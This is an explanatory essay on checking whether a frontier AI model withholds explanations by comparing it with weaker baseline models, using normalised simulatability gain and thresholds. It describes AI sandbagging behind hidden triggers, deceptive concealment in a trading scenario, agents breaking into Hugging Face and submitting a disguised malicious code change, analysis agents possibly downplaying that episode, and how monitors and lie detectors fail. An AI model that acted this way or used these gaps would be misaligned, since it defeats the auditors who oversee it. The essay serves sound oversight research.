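# Checking a Frontier AI Model's Explanations When the Comparison Models Know Less

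## Explanations, withholding, and why a weaker model serves as a yardstick

Developers and outside auditors often ask a large language model to explain why it took a certain step, what a part of its internal machinery does, or how a chemical reaction works. They use the answers to judge whether a system is fit for release and to work out what went wrong when it misbehaves. But a capable model may explain less than it could. One way to check is to ask the same question of a weaker model that the auditor has better reason to trust, and compare the two answers. The capable model is called the *subject model*, and the weaker one the *baseline model*. This check doesn't work on matters that only the subject model understands, because the baseline model can't explain them.

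A hypothetical case illustrates the auditor's difficulty. An engineer asks a coding model to fix a failing program. The model fixes it but also disables a logging routine unrelated to the fault. When an auditor asks why, the model answers, "I am not sure."

That answer may be true, in which case the model has no usable information about what led to the step. The information may instead exist somewhere in the network but never reach the part of the computation that produces sentences, so the model cannot put it into words. Or the model may be able to state the reason but not do so. This last case is *withholding*, which means deliberately giving less of an explanation than the model could give. If the model has no usable information, further questions are a waste of time. If it cannot put the information into words, a better prompt or some training may enable it to. If it is withholding, the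 auditor has reason to doubt its other answers too.

Investigators faced a real version of this problem in the summer of 2026, after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran roughly 5% of the attacking agents. In one episode, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocuous description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second agent assigned to review the episode replied that the first account might have overstated the concern. The investigators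 found no specific evidence that either agent had deliberately played the matter down, but they could not rule out that the model had lied somewhere in its analysis. Incompetence was another possible explanation, because the analysis agents had also overlooked a large amount of data and made up differences between two datasets.

### Ignorance, missing words and intent

Researchers have measured something close to a model's inability to put its knowledge into words. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They paired each correct answer with each wrong one and defined a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. For example, two correct phrasings and five wrong answers make ten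 pairs, and ranking eight of them properly gives a score of 0.8. An *external* method may use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, while an *internal* method may also use the network's hidden states, which the researchers read with a simple linear classifier.

The internal scores were 40% higher on average in relative terms, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Nobody had given these models a reason to hide anything, yet an auditor with access to the hidden states might have suspected concealment, while one with only the text would have concluded that the models didn't know the answers. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the gap may well be a different size in frontier models.

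Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a case that is harder to label. They added an activation pattern for a concept, such as death or truth, to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the opening turn of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When they asked plainly, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. They also used a logit lens, which converts a hidden state into the word probabilities it would yield if the computation stopped there. It showed a clear signal of the injection late in the network, which peaked around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and shrank before the output. When they added a document on how a model might detect such an injection, the probability of "yes" after a real injection rose to 39.9%, with false alarms still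 under 1%.

The model therefore answered "no" by default despite an internal signal to the contrary. The experiments did not test whether training had taught the model to deny such things or the last layers merely fail to carry the signal through. A helpful prompt does not reliably correct the problem either, since the same document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

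One useful test of whether a model is withholding information on purpose is whether its answer depends on what the listener already knows. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a model playing a stock trader that receives a secret tip about a merger, trades on it, and is later asked whether it had received non-public information. The tip is in the model's context, so a "no" conceals it. The experimenters varied whether the manager who reads the report already knew about the tip. With no money at stake either way, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for a Gemma model, and 13 points higher for a Qwen model, when the manager did not know. A model that had simply lost track of the tip would have no reason to answer differently depending on what the manager knew. The size of the effect changed with the framing, and a follow-up on the wording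 of the manager's beliefs was inconclusive, so the result is evidence of purpose in one staged scenario and does not establish a general way to detect it.

Withholding an explanation is one form of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to a model that conceals its true capabilities, which may mislead developers and auditors about the harm it could do. The wider term matters here because most detection experiments measure test scores, and conclusions about explanations have to rely on those experiments.

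### Why the text does not settle it

There is fairly strong evidence against relying on a close reading of a model's answer. Expressions of doubt are a poor guide to what the model has learned. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that a language model of classical Chinese produced more markers of uncertainty on questions whose answers it had learned than on other questions, because such phrases are rhetorical conventions in its source texts. That is one unusual model, and commercial assistants are trained very differently, but it shows that a model can produce "I am not sure" for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

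A full and thoughtful explanation is no safer to trust. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models guessed which of several texts came from a teenager, then were told the answer and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 was the most ready to diagnose itself. Some form of the word "stereotype" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than in any other model's. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six when the models judged the texts blind.

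Taylor and colleagues, working at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran the most direct test. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, and a blue team had to identify those two. One of them, which the red team called Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one. A sample question lists some furniture and some instruments, including five trombones, and asks for the number of instruments. With the trigger, Cedar correctly answers 11. Without it, Cedar works through a numbered list and arrives at 8. The small model works through a similar list and arrives at 6. Both wrong answers look like honest mistakes, though Cedar's is deliberate.

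In the first phase of the game, the blue team gave Cedar, which was sandbagging, only a 25% chance of doing so and judged it the only model fit to deploy. They gave 95% to Yew, an honest copy of the small model with inert layers added to make it look bigger. They had mistaken Yew's real ignorance for withholding and made the opposite mistake with Cedar. They later caught Cedar by training it on a single correct demonstration, after which its scores jumped, but this method requires someone to have a correct answer. The red team had also trained the deception in directly, which may make it harder to spot than a habit that arises by accident. However, all the tasks had clear right answers, and Taylor and colleagues expect sandbagging to be harder to detect on open-ended tasks, which would include most explanations.

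On a multiple-choice test, a score well below chance is a sign of withholding. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this sign from clinical psychology, where examiners use it to detect patients who feign memory loss. A person who does not know the answers scores at chance, so a person who scores well below chance must know them in order to avoid them. A prose explanation has no chance level, so the auditor needs another standard for how good it should have been.

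### Explaining oneself and explaining the world

The right standard depends on whether the model is explaining its own behaviour ("Why did you switch off the logging routine?") or something about the world ("Why does this alloy crack in seawater?"). For the alloy, the auditor can in principle test the explanation in a laboratory, and any other model may have learned the answer from the same textbooks. If a baseline model explains the alloy badly, that is probably because it knows less metallurgy.

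In the case of the logging routine, the subject may also have *privileged access*, an advantage in explaining itself that no outsider can get from its inputs and outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested for this by replacing a model's explanation of its own answer with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations gave more information about how it would behave on other inputs, even when the outside explainer was stronger. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found the same pattern in models trained to describe their internal processes, and noted that models often lack this skill without training. This is another reason to consider whether a model is unable to explain itself before suspecting that it is deliberately withholding an explanation.

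Other work is more sceptical about introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a limited, functional kind of self-awareness in current models and warns that apparent introspection is often an illusion. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the experiments it examines, a simple linear classifier that sees only the input does as well as the models' own self-reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, which seems fair. For an auditor, this means a baseline may explain the subject's behaviour poorly because it can only observe the subject from outside, a problem that a more capable baseline would not necessarily fix.

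### The model as a teacher

If the model being studied cooperates, researchers can make use of its superior knowledge. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues for treating the model as a teacher. Most interpretability research inspects a network's internals, but this paper proposes a conversation over many turns. The model works out what its pupil knows and misunderstands, then volunteers suitable explanations to help the pupil understand the model better.

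The approach is most promising for concepts that no human yet has. Earlier work extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays above human level, and taught them to grandmasters. Kim and colleagues imagine a conversational version that detects when a player is comfortable with sacrifices but weak on complex positional play, and sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. To test whether the player has learned a concept, they would ask the player to predict how it applies to new positions and compare the predictions with the machine's evaluations. Where those evaluations can't be queried, they would use outcomes instead, such as whether the player's rating goes up.

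All of this assumes that the model is willing to teach, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. An interactive method may miss important behaviour in a model that tries to mislead, so they recommend inspecting the internals instead where the stakes are high and deception is possible. They propose one partial exception, "open-model surgery", in which researchers would question a model while altering its internal activity, so that a false explanation would have to stay consistent with the resulting evidence. They also concede that models often lack information about why they perform well or badly, so even an honest model will sometimes be unable to explain itself.

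As the stock-trading experiment illustrates, a model needs a picture of what its pupil does not know both to teach well and to withhold information without being caught. So the better the subject model is at the kind of teaching Kim and colleagues want, the less an auditor can rely on catching it in a clumsy omission.

### What a weaker model offers, and what it costs

Auditors therefore look for a second opinion from a model that is less likely to withhold what it knows. They turn to weaker models partly because they think these are less able to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The evidence for this is indirect. Taylor and colleagues list abilities that sandbagging draws on and that frontier models have already shown: recognising when they are being tested, behaving differently during tests, and lowering their performance to match a weaker model's. A model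 that lacks these abilities cannot use them to sandbag. *Below-Chance Blindness* also found that small models told to underperform did so crudely, by favouring certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. This crudeness is somewhat reassuring, but it does not prove that a model has good intentions.

Weaker models are also easy to obtain. The blue team's trusted reference in the auditing game was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. A developer also has an even closer comparison in earlier checkpoints, the snapshots it saves during training. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's researchers manually checked cases where that model's scores had dropped a lot from earlier checkpoints to later ones, and found nothing alarming. The company added that such a test could still miss sufficiently subtle sandbagging.

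A weaker model also sets a minimum. If a small model can explain why the alloy cracks, a much larger one should do at least as well, and a shortfall needs explaining. How to score the two explanations against each other is a separate question, but the principle requires no theory of what the larger model knows. It is still only a rule of thumb. In the auditing game, the 8-billion-parameter reference model avoided defeat in noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent 97% of the time, which was surprisingly high compared with some far larger models. By that standard, an honest large model could appear to be sandbagging. A model that copies the baseline's level, as Cedar did, also meets the minimum without revealing that it can do better.

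Choosing a baseline means trading trust against knowledge. A small model is trustworthy chiefly because it lacks the abilities that scheming requires, but a model that small also lacks the knowledge of chemistry, mathematics and other fields that the subject's explanations may draw on. An auditor who chooses a stronger baseline can check more of those explanations but has less reason to trust the baseline. A *peer model*, at the far end of this trade-off, has roughly the subject's capability but was trained independently of it. It may know nearly everything the subject knows, but at first sight an auditor who doubts the subject has about as much reason to doubt the peer.

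## Running the comparison with a weaker model

After choosing a baseline model, an auditor runs the comparison in six steps: pick the phenomena, ask both models to explain them using the same prompt, score the explanations without knowing which model wrote each one, compare the scores, decide how large a shortfall counts as suspicious, and investigate any shortfall larger than that. No published experiment seems to have applied all six steps to a model suspected of withholding, so most of the evidence comes from studies with other aims.

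### Choosing phenomena and collecting explanations

A phenomenon suits the comparison if the auditor can later check whether an explanation of it was good. For a model's behaviour, this means behaviour that changes measurably when someone edits the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called CHIVE that finds such behaviour automatically. It samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most from real user conversations, and a second model flags anything unexpected. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

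In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30. A good explanation would therefore attribute the mistake to the parameter names, so that a reader could predict the effect of renaming them.

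Karvonen and colleagues also removed behaviour that no explanation could be expected to predict, such as a story's protagonist changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. An auditor should make similar exclusions before seeing any explanations, because an auditor who excludes cases afterwards can easily keep the ones that confirm a suspicion.

Both models then get the same transcript, the same question and the same limit on length. The exact wording of the prompt may not matter much. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested prompts that told a Qwen model it was a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist, with similar variations for two other tasks, and found no significant change in how useful its explanations were. The format of the explanation does matter, since explanations that Qwen models wrote for users averaged 135 words and helped readers more than the models'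 raw reasoning, which averaged 722. An auditor who compared one model's reasoning with the other's finished explanation would also be measuring this difference in format.

### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

Karvonen and colleagues tried scoring explanations by asking a language model whether each one was correct, and found this unreliable. Explanations often named something close to the real cause without quite matching it, and longer explanations could score higher just because they contained more guesses.

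The alternative is to measure how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) set out this approach and called it *counterfactual simulatability*. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then infers how the model would answer a related question, or concludes that there is no way to tell. The observer can also be another language model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both human and model observers.

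An observer may predict well without any explanation, so the auditor needs to measure accuracy twice. The *simulatability gain* is the difference between the two results:

simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation) − (accuracy without explanation)

A gain of five points is more impressive when the observer was already right 90% of the time than when the observer was right 60% of the time, because there was less left to improve. *Normalised simulatability gain*, or NSG, allows for this by dividing by the largest gain possible:

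NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

An NSG of 1 means the explanation made the observer's predictions perfect, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it made them less accurate. Explanations by Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy by 7.4 points from 74.0%, and those by Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 8.1 points from 71.6%, so both models have an NSG of 28.4%.

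Suppose an auditor wants to know why the coding model from the previous section disabled a logging routine. The auditor writes 2,000 related tasks, runs the subject on each, and records whether it disables logging again. An observer who sees only the original episode predicts the outcome correctly 70% of the time. The baseline's explanation, based on the transcript, is that the subject switches off logging when log messages clutter the test output. This raises the observer's accuracy to 78.4%, so the NSG is 8.4/30, or 28%. The subject's own explanation is only that it was tidying up. This raises accuracy to 73%, for an NSG of 3/30, or 10%. The auditor flags the subject for investigation because a weaker model that can only observe it from outside explained its behaviour much better than it did.

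Both explanations in this example are about the *subject's* behaviour, so they share a starting accuracy of 70%. If each model explained its own behaviour instead, the auditor would be comparing performance on two different problems. The same arithmetic could work for explanations of facts about the world. For example, given an explanation of why an alloy cracks in seawater, the observer would predict laboratory results at other temperatures and salt concentrations.

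The related cases also have to be close to the original. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* repeats an example in which a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to guess what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, because the explanation didn't include it.

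The auditor should use the same observers for both models' explanations and remove anything that identifies which model wrote them. Explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% with Qwen3-32B as the observer, and from 79.4% to 84.2% with Gemini 3 Flash. By the formula above, these gains give an NSG of 34% and 23%, so using a different observer for each model could produce a gap of 11 points even if the explanations were equally good. Another observer, Gemma-3-27B, seemed to favour explanations by other Gemma models, which is a reason to use observers unrelated to either model being compared.

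### Setting the threshold

Some shortfalls will arise by chance. In the example, the observer's accuracy differs by 5.4 points between the two explanations. If the two sets of predictions are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 4.3 points with only 200 related tasks, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. NSG is especially unstable when the observer is already accurate without help. At a starting accuracy of 95%, each additional point of accuracy adds 20 points of NSG.

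Apart from sampling error, two honest models may also differ in how well they explain things. The auditor can estimate the size of this effect by running the whole procedure on pairs of models they have no reason to suspect. If the stronger model falls short by more than 12 points of NSG in only one such trial in twenty, a threshold of 12 points gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The subject's shortfall of 18 points exceeds that threshold.

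*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) shows, in the related setting of test scores, that a threshold of this kind can miss a model that underperforms on every question. The researchers prompted models to underperform, looked for unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, and set the threshold to raise false alarms 10% of the time. This check flagged 90% of the runs in which the model underperformed on targeted questions and 97% of those in which a trigger set off the underperformance. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which the model underperformed on everything, since a model that does uniformly worse looks like a less able one. A second check compared each model's performance on 40 questions with its own past record and caught 84% of these uniform cases. Together, the two checks detected 94–97% of all runs in which models underperformed as prompted.

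A model that explains everything slightly less well than it could will have a lower average NSG but may not stand out on any single topic. A model that holds back on only one topic may have a normal average. The auditor therefore needs one threshold for the average and another for individual topics. The second must be stricter because checking many topics creates more chances for a false alarm.

### The nearest existing study

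*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* introduced NSG and ran the closest existing experiment to this comparison. It tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families in January 2026. Each model answered binary questions from seven datasets and explained its answers. Some questions asked whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, or whether an employee was about to leave a company. Others described a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which group of people it should hit.

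For each question, the researchers chose a similar case from the same dataset. In the medical, employment and financial datasets, the two cases differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol level. Using real cases avoids the impossible people that artificial edits can produce. One earlier method, applied to the breast cancer data, generated a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. The set contained 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each dataset. Five models acted as observers, four of which were among the 18 under test. They predicted the answer to the second question with and without the explanation of the first.

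Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a small Gemma model. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the observers' errors. NSG also varied widely by topic, averaging 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations had an NSG of −30.4%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a typical score on one topic is typical on another.

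The researchers called an explanation *highly misleading* if it led all five observers to the wrong prediction. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women on a crossing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier and explained that a car should not swerve into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the sexes, both models chose to swerve.

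The overall pattern suggests that this is not concealment of a bias, though an auditor might take it for that. In the income dataset, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their level of education did. The researchers concluded that the models mostly had trouble putting their reasoning about the most relevant features into words. Even a serious shortfall in a single explanation is therefore weak evidence of withholding.

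The study's test for privileged access is the part closest to an audit. The researchers swapped explanations between model families and compared the resulting NSG. They used the top three models of each family, and observers unrelated to the model that wrote the explanation.

| Family of the model whose behaviour observers predicted | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Difference, in percentage points |
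|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, although Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a test of their own. The two columns are still close, which is the more striking result for an audit. Another model's explanation provided around nine-tenths of the benefit, which suggests that an outside model can serve as a useful baseline on questions like these. The results also suggest that an honest subject should score a few points above that baseline, so a subject that only matches it may already be holding something back. However, an auditor would need thousands of cases to use such a small difference as a threshold.

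The substitute explanations in this experiment came from models explaining their own answers, whereas the baseline in an audit would try to explain the subject's answers. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, and Sonnet stressed her low pay and junior post given her age and education. When the researchers described a similar employee with a higher degree and a few more years at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five observers correctly predicted each model's answer about the second employee when they saw that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they saw the other model's. A baseline trying to explain GPT-5.2's answer might have done better than Sonnet's explanation of its own.

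A substitute explanation had to come from a model that originally gave the same answer as the model being tested. This made the comparison fair, since otherwise the explanations would support different conclusions. But it also meant that the researchers had to drop any question on which no model from another family agreed with the tested model, and an auditor of a frontier model would particularly want to check those cases.

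The tasks gave the models no clear reason to misreport their reasoning. The experiment measured *faithfulness*, or how well an explanation reflects what actually drives a model's answers. The researchers say it remains an open question how faithfulness in this experiment relates to faithfulness in a model that is trying to hide something. The NSG figures come only from these tasks, so they don't show how far the score would fall if a model began to withhold information.

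It is also unclear whether the method works outside such tidy questions. Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of odd behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, using five observers that ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations by two Qwen models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 397 billion, did not help the observers. The researchers then trained the models to give more specific explanations. These helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident and often wrong. If honest explanations of a phenomenon have an NSG near zero, a model that withholds information can't score noticeably lower, so the comparison can't detect the withholding. An auditor should therefore confirm that the baseline's explanations help the observers before drawing conclusions from the subject's score.

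### False alarms

An unusual style can cause false alarms. In the auditing game from the previous section, Taylor and colleagues let the red team give honest models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, that didn't affect their accuracy. Even with its trusted reference model, the blue team wrongly flagged all three honest models in the first phase, partly because these habits made ordinary answers look suspicious. Scoring by prediction offers some protection, since a strangely worded explanation can still help an observer make predictions. The auditor can also have a third model rewrite both explanations in the same plain style, as long as the rewrites keep their content.

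Randomness in the subject's answers also limits the score, because no explanation can make a model fully predictable if it answers the same question differently each time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated this limit by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. An observer who always knew each model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. Actual scores were about 35% for both, so randomness explained less than half of the shortfall. Randomness limits both scores equally when both explanations concern the subject's behaviour. But if each model explains its own behaviour, a subject that answers less consistently than the baseline model would look worse even if it were completely open.

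An honest admission of doubt can also lower the score. In one car dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that the two outcomes were equivalent and that it had chosen between them arbitrarily. This may have been true, but it doesn't help an observer predict the model's answers. Across all 18 models, explanations raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence in its answer and by only 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. Before concluding that a vague explanation withholds information, the auditor should ask the original question several times to see whether the answer varies.

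The most serious problem affects detectors that learn to recognise deception from examples. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that convert a text into a list of numbers and classify it as deceptive or honest (*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, ICLR 2026). These caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the test mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model. The detectors had learned to tell which model wrote a text, and could also separate two models that were both honest.

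The subject and the baseline are different models, so a detector trained on explanations from both could appear to recognise withholding when it was only recognising the subject. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in *trusted monitoring*, in which a trusted model reads another model's output and rates how suspicious it is. The suspicion ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with the correctness of the answers. Such a monitor would flag an honest subject for wrong answers and could miss a deceptive subject whose answers were correct.

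They recommend three controls that an auditor could adapt. The first is to test the method on pairs of texts from a single model. The auditor could ask the baseline model to explain a set of phenomena fully, then instruct it to hold back, and check that the procedure detects the difference. The second is to compare two honest models, as in the trials for setting a threshold, and see how often the procedure flags one of them. The third is to compare explanations only among equally correct answers, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as signs of deception.

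### Investigating a shortfall

A shortfall that remains after these controls could have several causes, and the auditor's next step is to find out which one applies. Asking the subject directly helps little, because ordinary models also confess to sandbagging. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested such models with 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly confessed on three, including one that asked whether it had been trained to imitate a weaker model. Llama-3.1-8B, which the blue team had used as its trusted reference, wrongly confessed on six.

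Training a model to recognise its own lies helps less with kinds of lie it was not trained on. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog collected lies from open-weight models in 12 settings and trained the same models to classify whether they had lied. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, where 0.5 is chance. Training raised this score from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but the detectors reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds they had not seen. This limits their use in audits, because an auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of withholding to train for.

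Tools that read a model's internal activity have not helped with this sort of question so far. Karvonen and colleagues gave observers three such tools that had worked in earlier auditing games and asked them to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. Their output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

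A more promising check is to ask for the same explanation in many different ways. *Same Question, Different Lies* is based on the idea that a model that doesn't understand something should be confused in much the same way however the question is phrased. A model that feigns ignorance has to choose how to appear weak each time, so its answers may vary more. The method measures how much the answers differ in meaning, and it needs neither access to the model's internals nor examples of sandbagging. Lin and colleagues report that a check of this kind caught only 67% of cases of fake incompetence with a 5% false-alarm rate, although the plain-language summary of *Same Question, Different Lies* calls its detection reliable.

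The auditor might ask the coding model about the logging routine in twenty ways. If the subject gives an unrelated reason each time, that is evidence of withholding, especially if the baseline's account stays the same. If the subject always says that it was tidying up, the result is harder to interpret, because it may know nothing more or may have settled on one short answer with no details to contradict.

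## Why withholding goes unseen where the weaker model is ignorant

An auditor investigates only after the subject has scored below the baseline. If the baseline can't explain a phenomenon, a subject that gives no explanation doesn't score below it, so the auditor doesn't investigate. These phenomena make up the comparison's *coverage gap*, where the auditor cannot tell withholding from ignorance.

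### How much a subject can hold back unnoticed

Four numbers describe the situation, all in points of NSG, the share of an observer's errors that an explanation removes. The baseline's explanation scores *b* and the subject's scores *s*. The best explanation the subject could have given would score *c*, which the auditor doesn't know. The auditor flags the subject if the shortfall exceeds a threshold *t*:

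b − s > t

The subject has withheld c − s. Adding c − b to both sides gives the same condition in terms of the amount withheld:

c − s > (c − b) + t

The right-hand side is the amount the subject can withhold without setting off the alarm. It grows by one point for each point that the subject's ability exceeds the baseline's. In the logging example, the baseline scored 28% and the threshold was 12 points. If the subject could have reached 60%, it could withhold 44 points, give an explanation that scores only 16%, and still pass.

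A subject that answers "I don't know" leaves the observer no better informed, so it scores about 0. Withholding can therefore produce a shortfall of at most *b*. If *b* is no larger than *t*, the subject can refuse to explain anything and still pass. A threshold of 12 points would allow this for typical explanations of the self-driving car dilemmas, whose average NSG was only 6%.

Inventing an explanation is riskier for the subject than withholding one, because a false explanation can mislead the observer and score below 0. Even if the baseline scores 0, an explanation with an NSG of −20% would fall short of it by more than the threshold. The comparison can therefore detect some false explanations but not withholding, although honest models sometimes score below 0 too.

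### Silence as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how suspicious an auditor should be of "I don't know". Let *k* be the probability, before the auditor asks, that the subject knows the explanation. Let *w* be the probability that a subject that knows it will withhold it. If a subject that doesn't know always admits it, then

P(withholding, given silence) = kw / (kw + 1 − k)

Suppose the auditor thinks that the subject withholds 10% of what it knows. If the auditor is 95% sure that the subject knows why an alloy cracks, there is a 66% chance that silence on that question is withholding. If the auditor is only 25% sure, the chance falls to 3%.

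This limit holds even for a more suspicious auditor. If *w* is 1, so that the subject withholds everything it knows, the formula gives *k*, which means silence can't make the auditor more confident that the subject knows the explanation than they were before asking. But the limit is higher for a subject that often bluffs when it is ignorant, because its silence is then stronger evidence that it is withholding. If it admits ignorance only half the time, the 3% in the example becomes 6%.

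When the baseline explains a phenomenon, the auditor has reason to assign a high *k*, because a stronger model very probably knows what a weaker one does. The baseline's failure provides no such reason, because the auditor would expect a weak model to fail on a hard question whether or not the subject could answer it. Evidence that the subject knows the answer then has to come from somewhere else, such as a peer model, an explanation that the auditor has kept back, or a scaling trend.

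### An invented audit of 200 phenomena

Suppose an auditor asks both models to explain 200 phenomena. The baseline explains 140 of them, and the subject matches it on every one. The baseline can't explain the other 60. The subject explains 15 of these and says it doesn't know the explanation for the remaining 45. The comparison shows that the subject withheld none of the explanations the baseline could give, but it can't show whether the subject is withholding explanations for the 45.

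If the subject withheld at a rate *r* on phenomena like the 140, the probability of finding no shortfall in 140 independent trials would be (1 − r)^140. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 2.1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate on such phenomena is below that.

That bound covers only withholding that the check would detect. If half of all cases of withholding were too small to exceed the threshold, the bound would double to 4.2%. The bound also assumes that cases are independent. A subject might withhold across a whole field, such as computer security, and 140 questions from a handful of fields would then provide far fewer than 140 independent tests.

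The bound doesn't apply to the 45. The auditor sorted the phenomena by whether the baseline could explain them, so all 140 in the group differ from the other 60 in the respect that matters. A bigger sample of the same kind wouldn't help. With 1,400 clean results, the bound would fall to 0.2%, but the auditor would know no more about the 45.

Very different subjects could produce the same record on these 60 phenomena:

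| Phenomena the subject knows | Explains | Withholds | Truly ignorant of | Professes ignorance on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 60 | 15 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The auditor can calculate the share of phenomena that the subject both knows and reveals, k(1 − w), but not *k* or *w* separately. That share is 15 out of 60, or 25%. The subject may have withheld nothing, or it may have withheld explanations for as much as 22.5% of the whole audit. Its 15 explanations may also be incomplete, since the auditor has nothing to compare them with. Reporting "no withholding found in 200 phenomena" would therefore be misleading. A fair summary would be that 140 phenomena showed no detectable withholding and that the comparison could not test the other 60. Applying the 2.1% figure to those 60 requires an argument that the subject is as open about unchecked phenomena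 as about checked ones.

### What economists learned about silence

Sellers who know more than their customers raise the same problem. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague or stay silent but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale.

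If a seller writes "at least six" on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, they treat an unlabelled box as empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even when it is low.

Economists call this process *unravelling*. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, imagines students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest have an average of 2.9, so anyone above 2.9 would do better to reveal theirs. The average of the silent students then drops to 2.45, which gives everyone above that level a reason to reveal their grades too. This continues until silence is a sign of the lowest possible grade.

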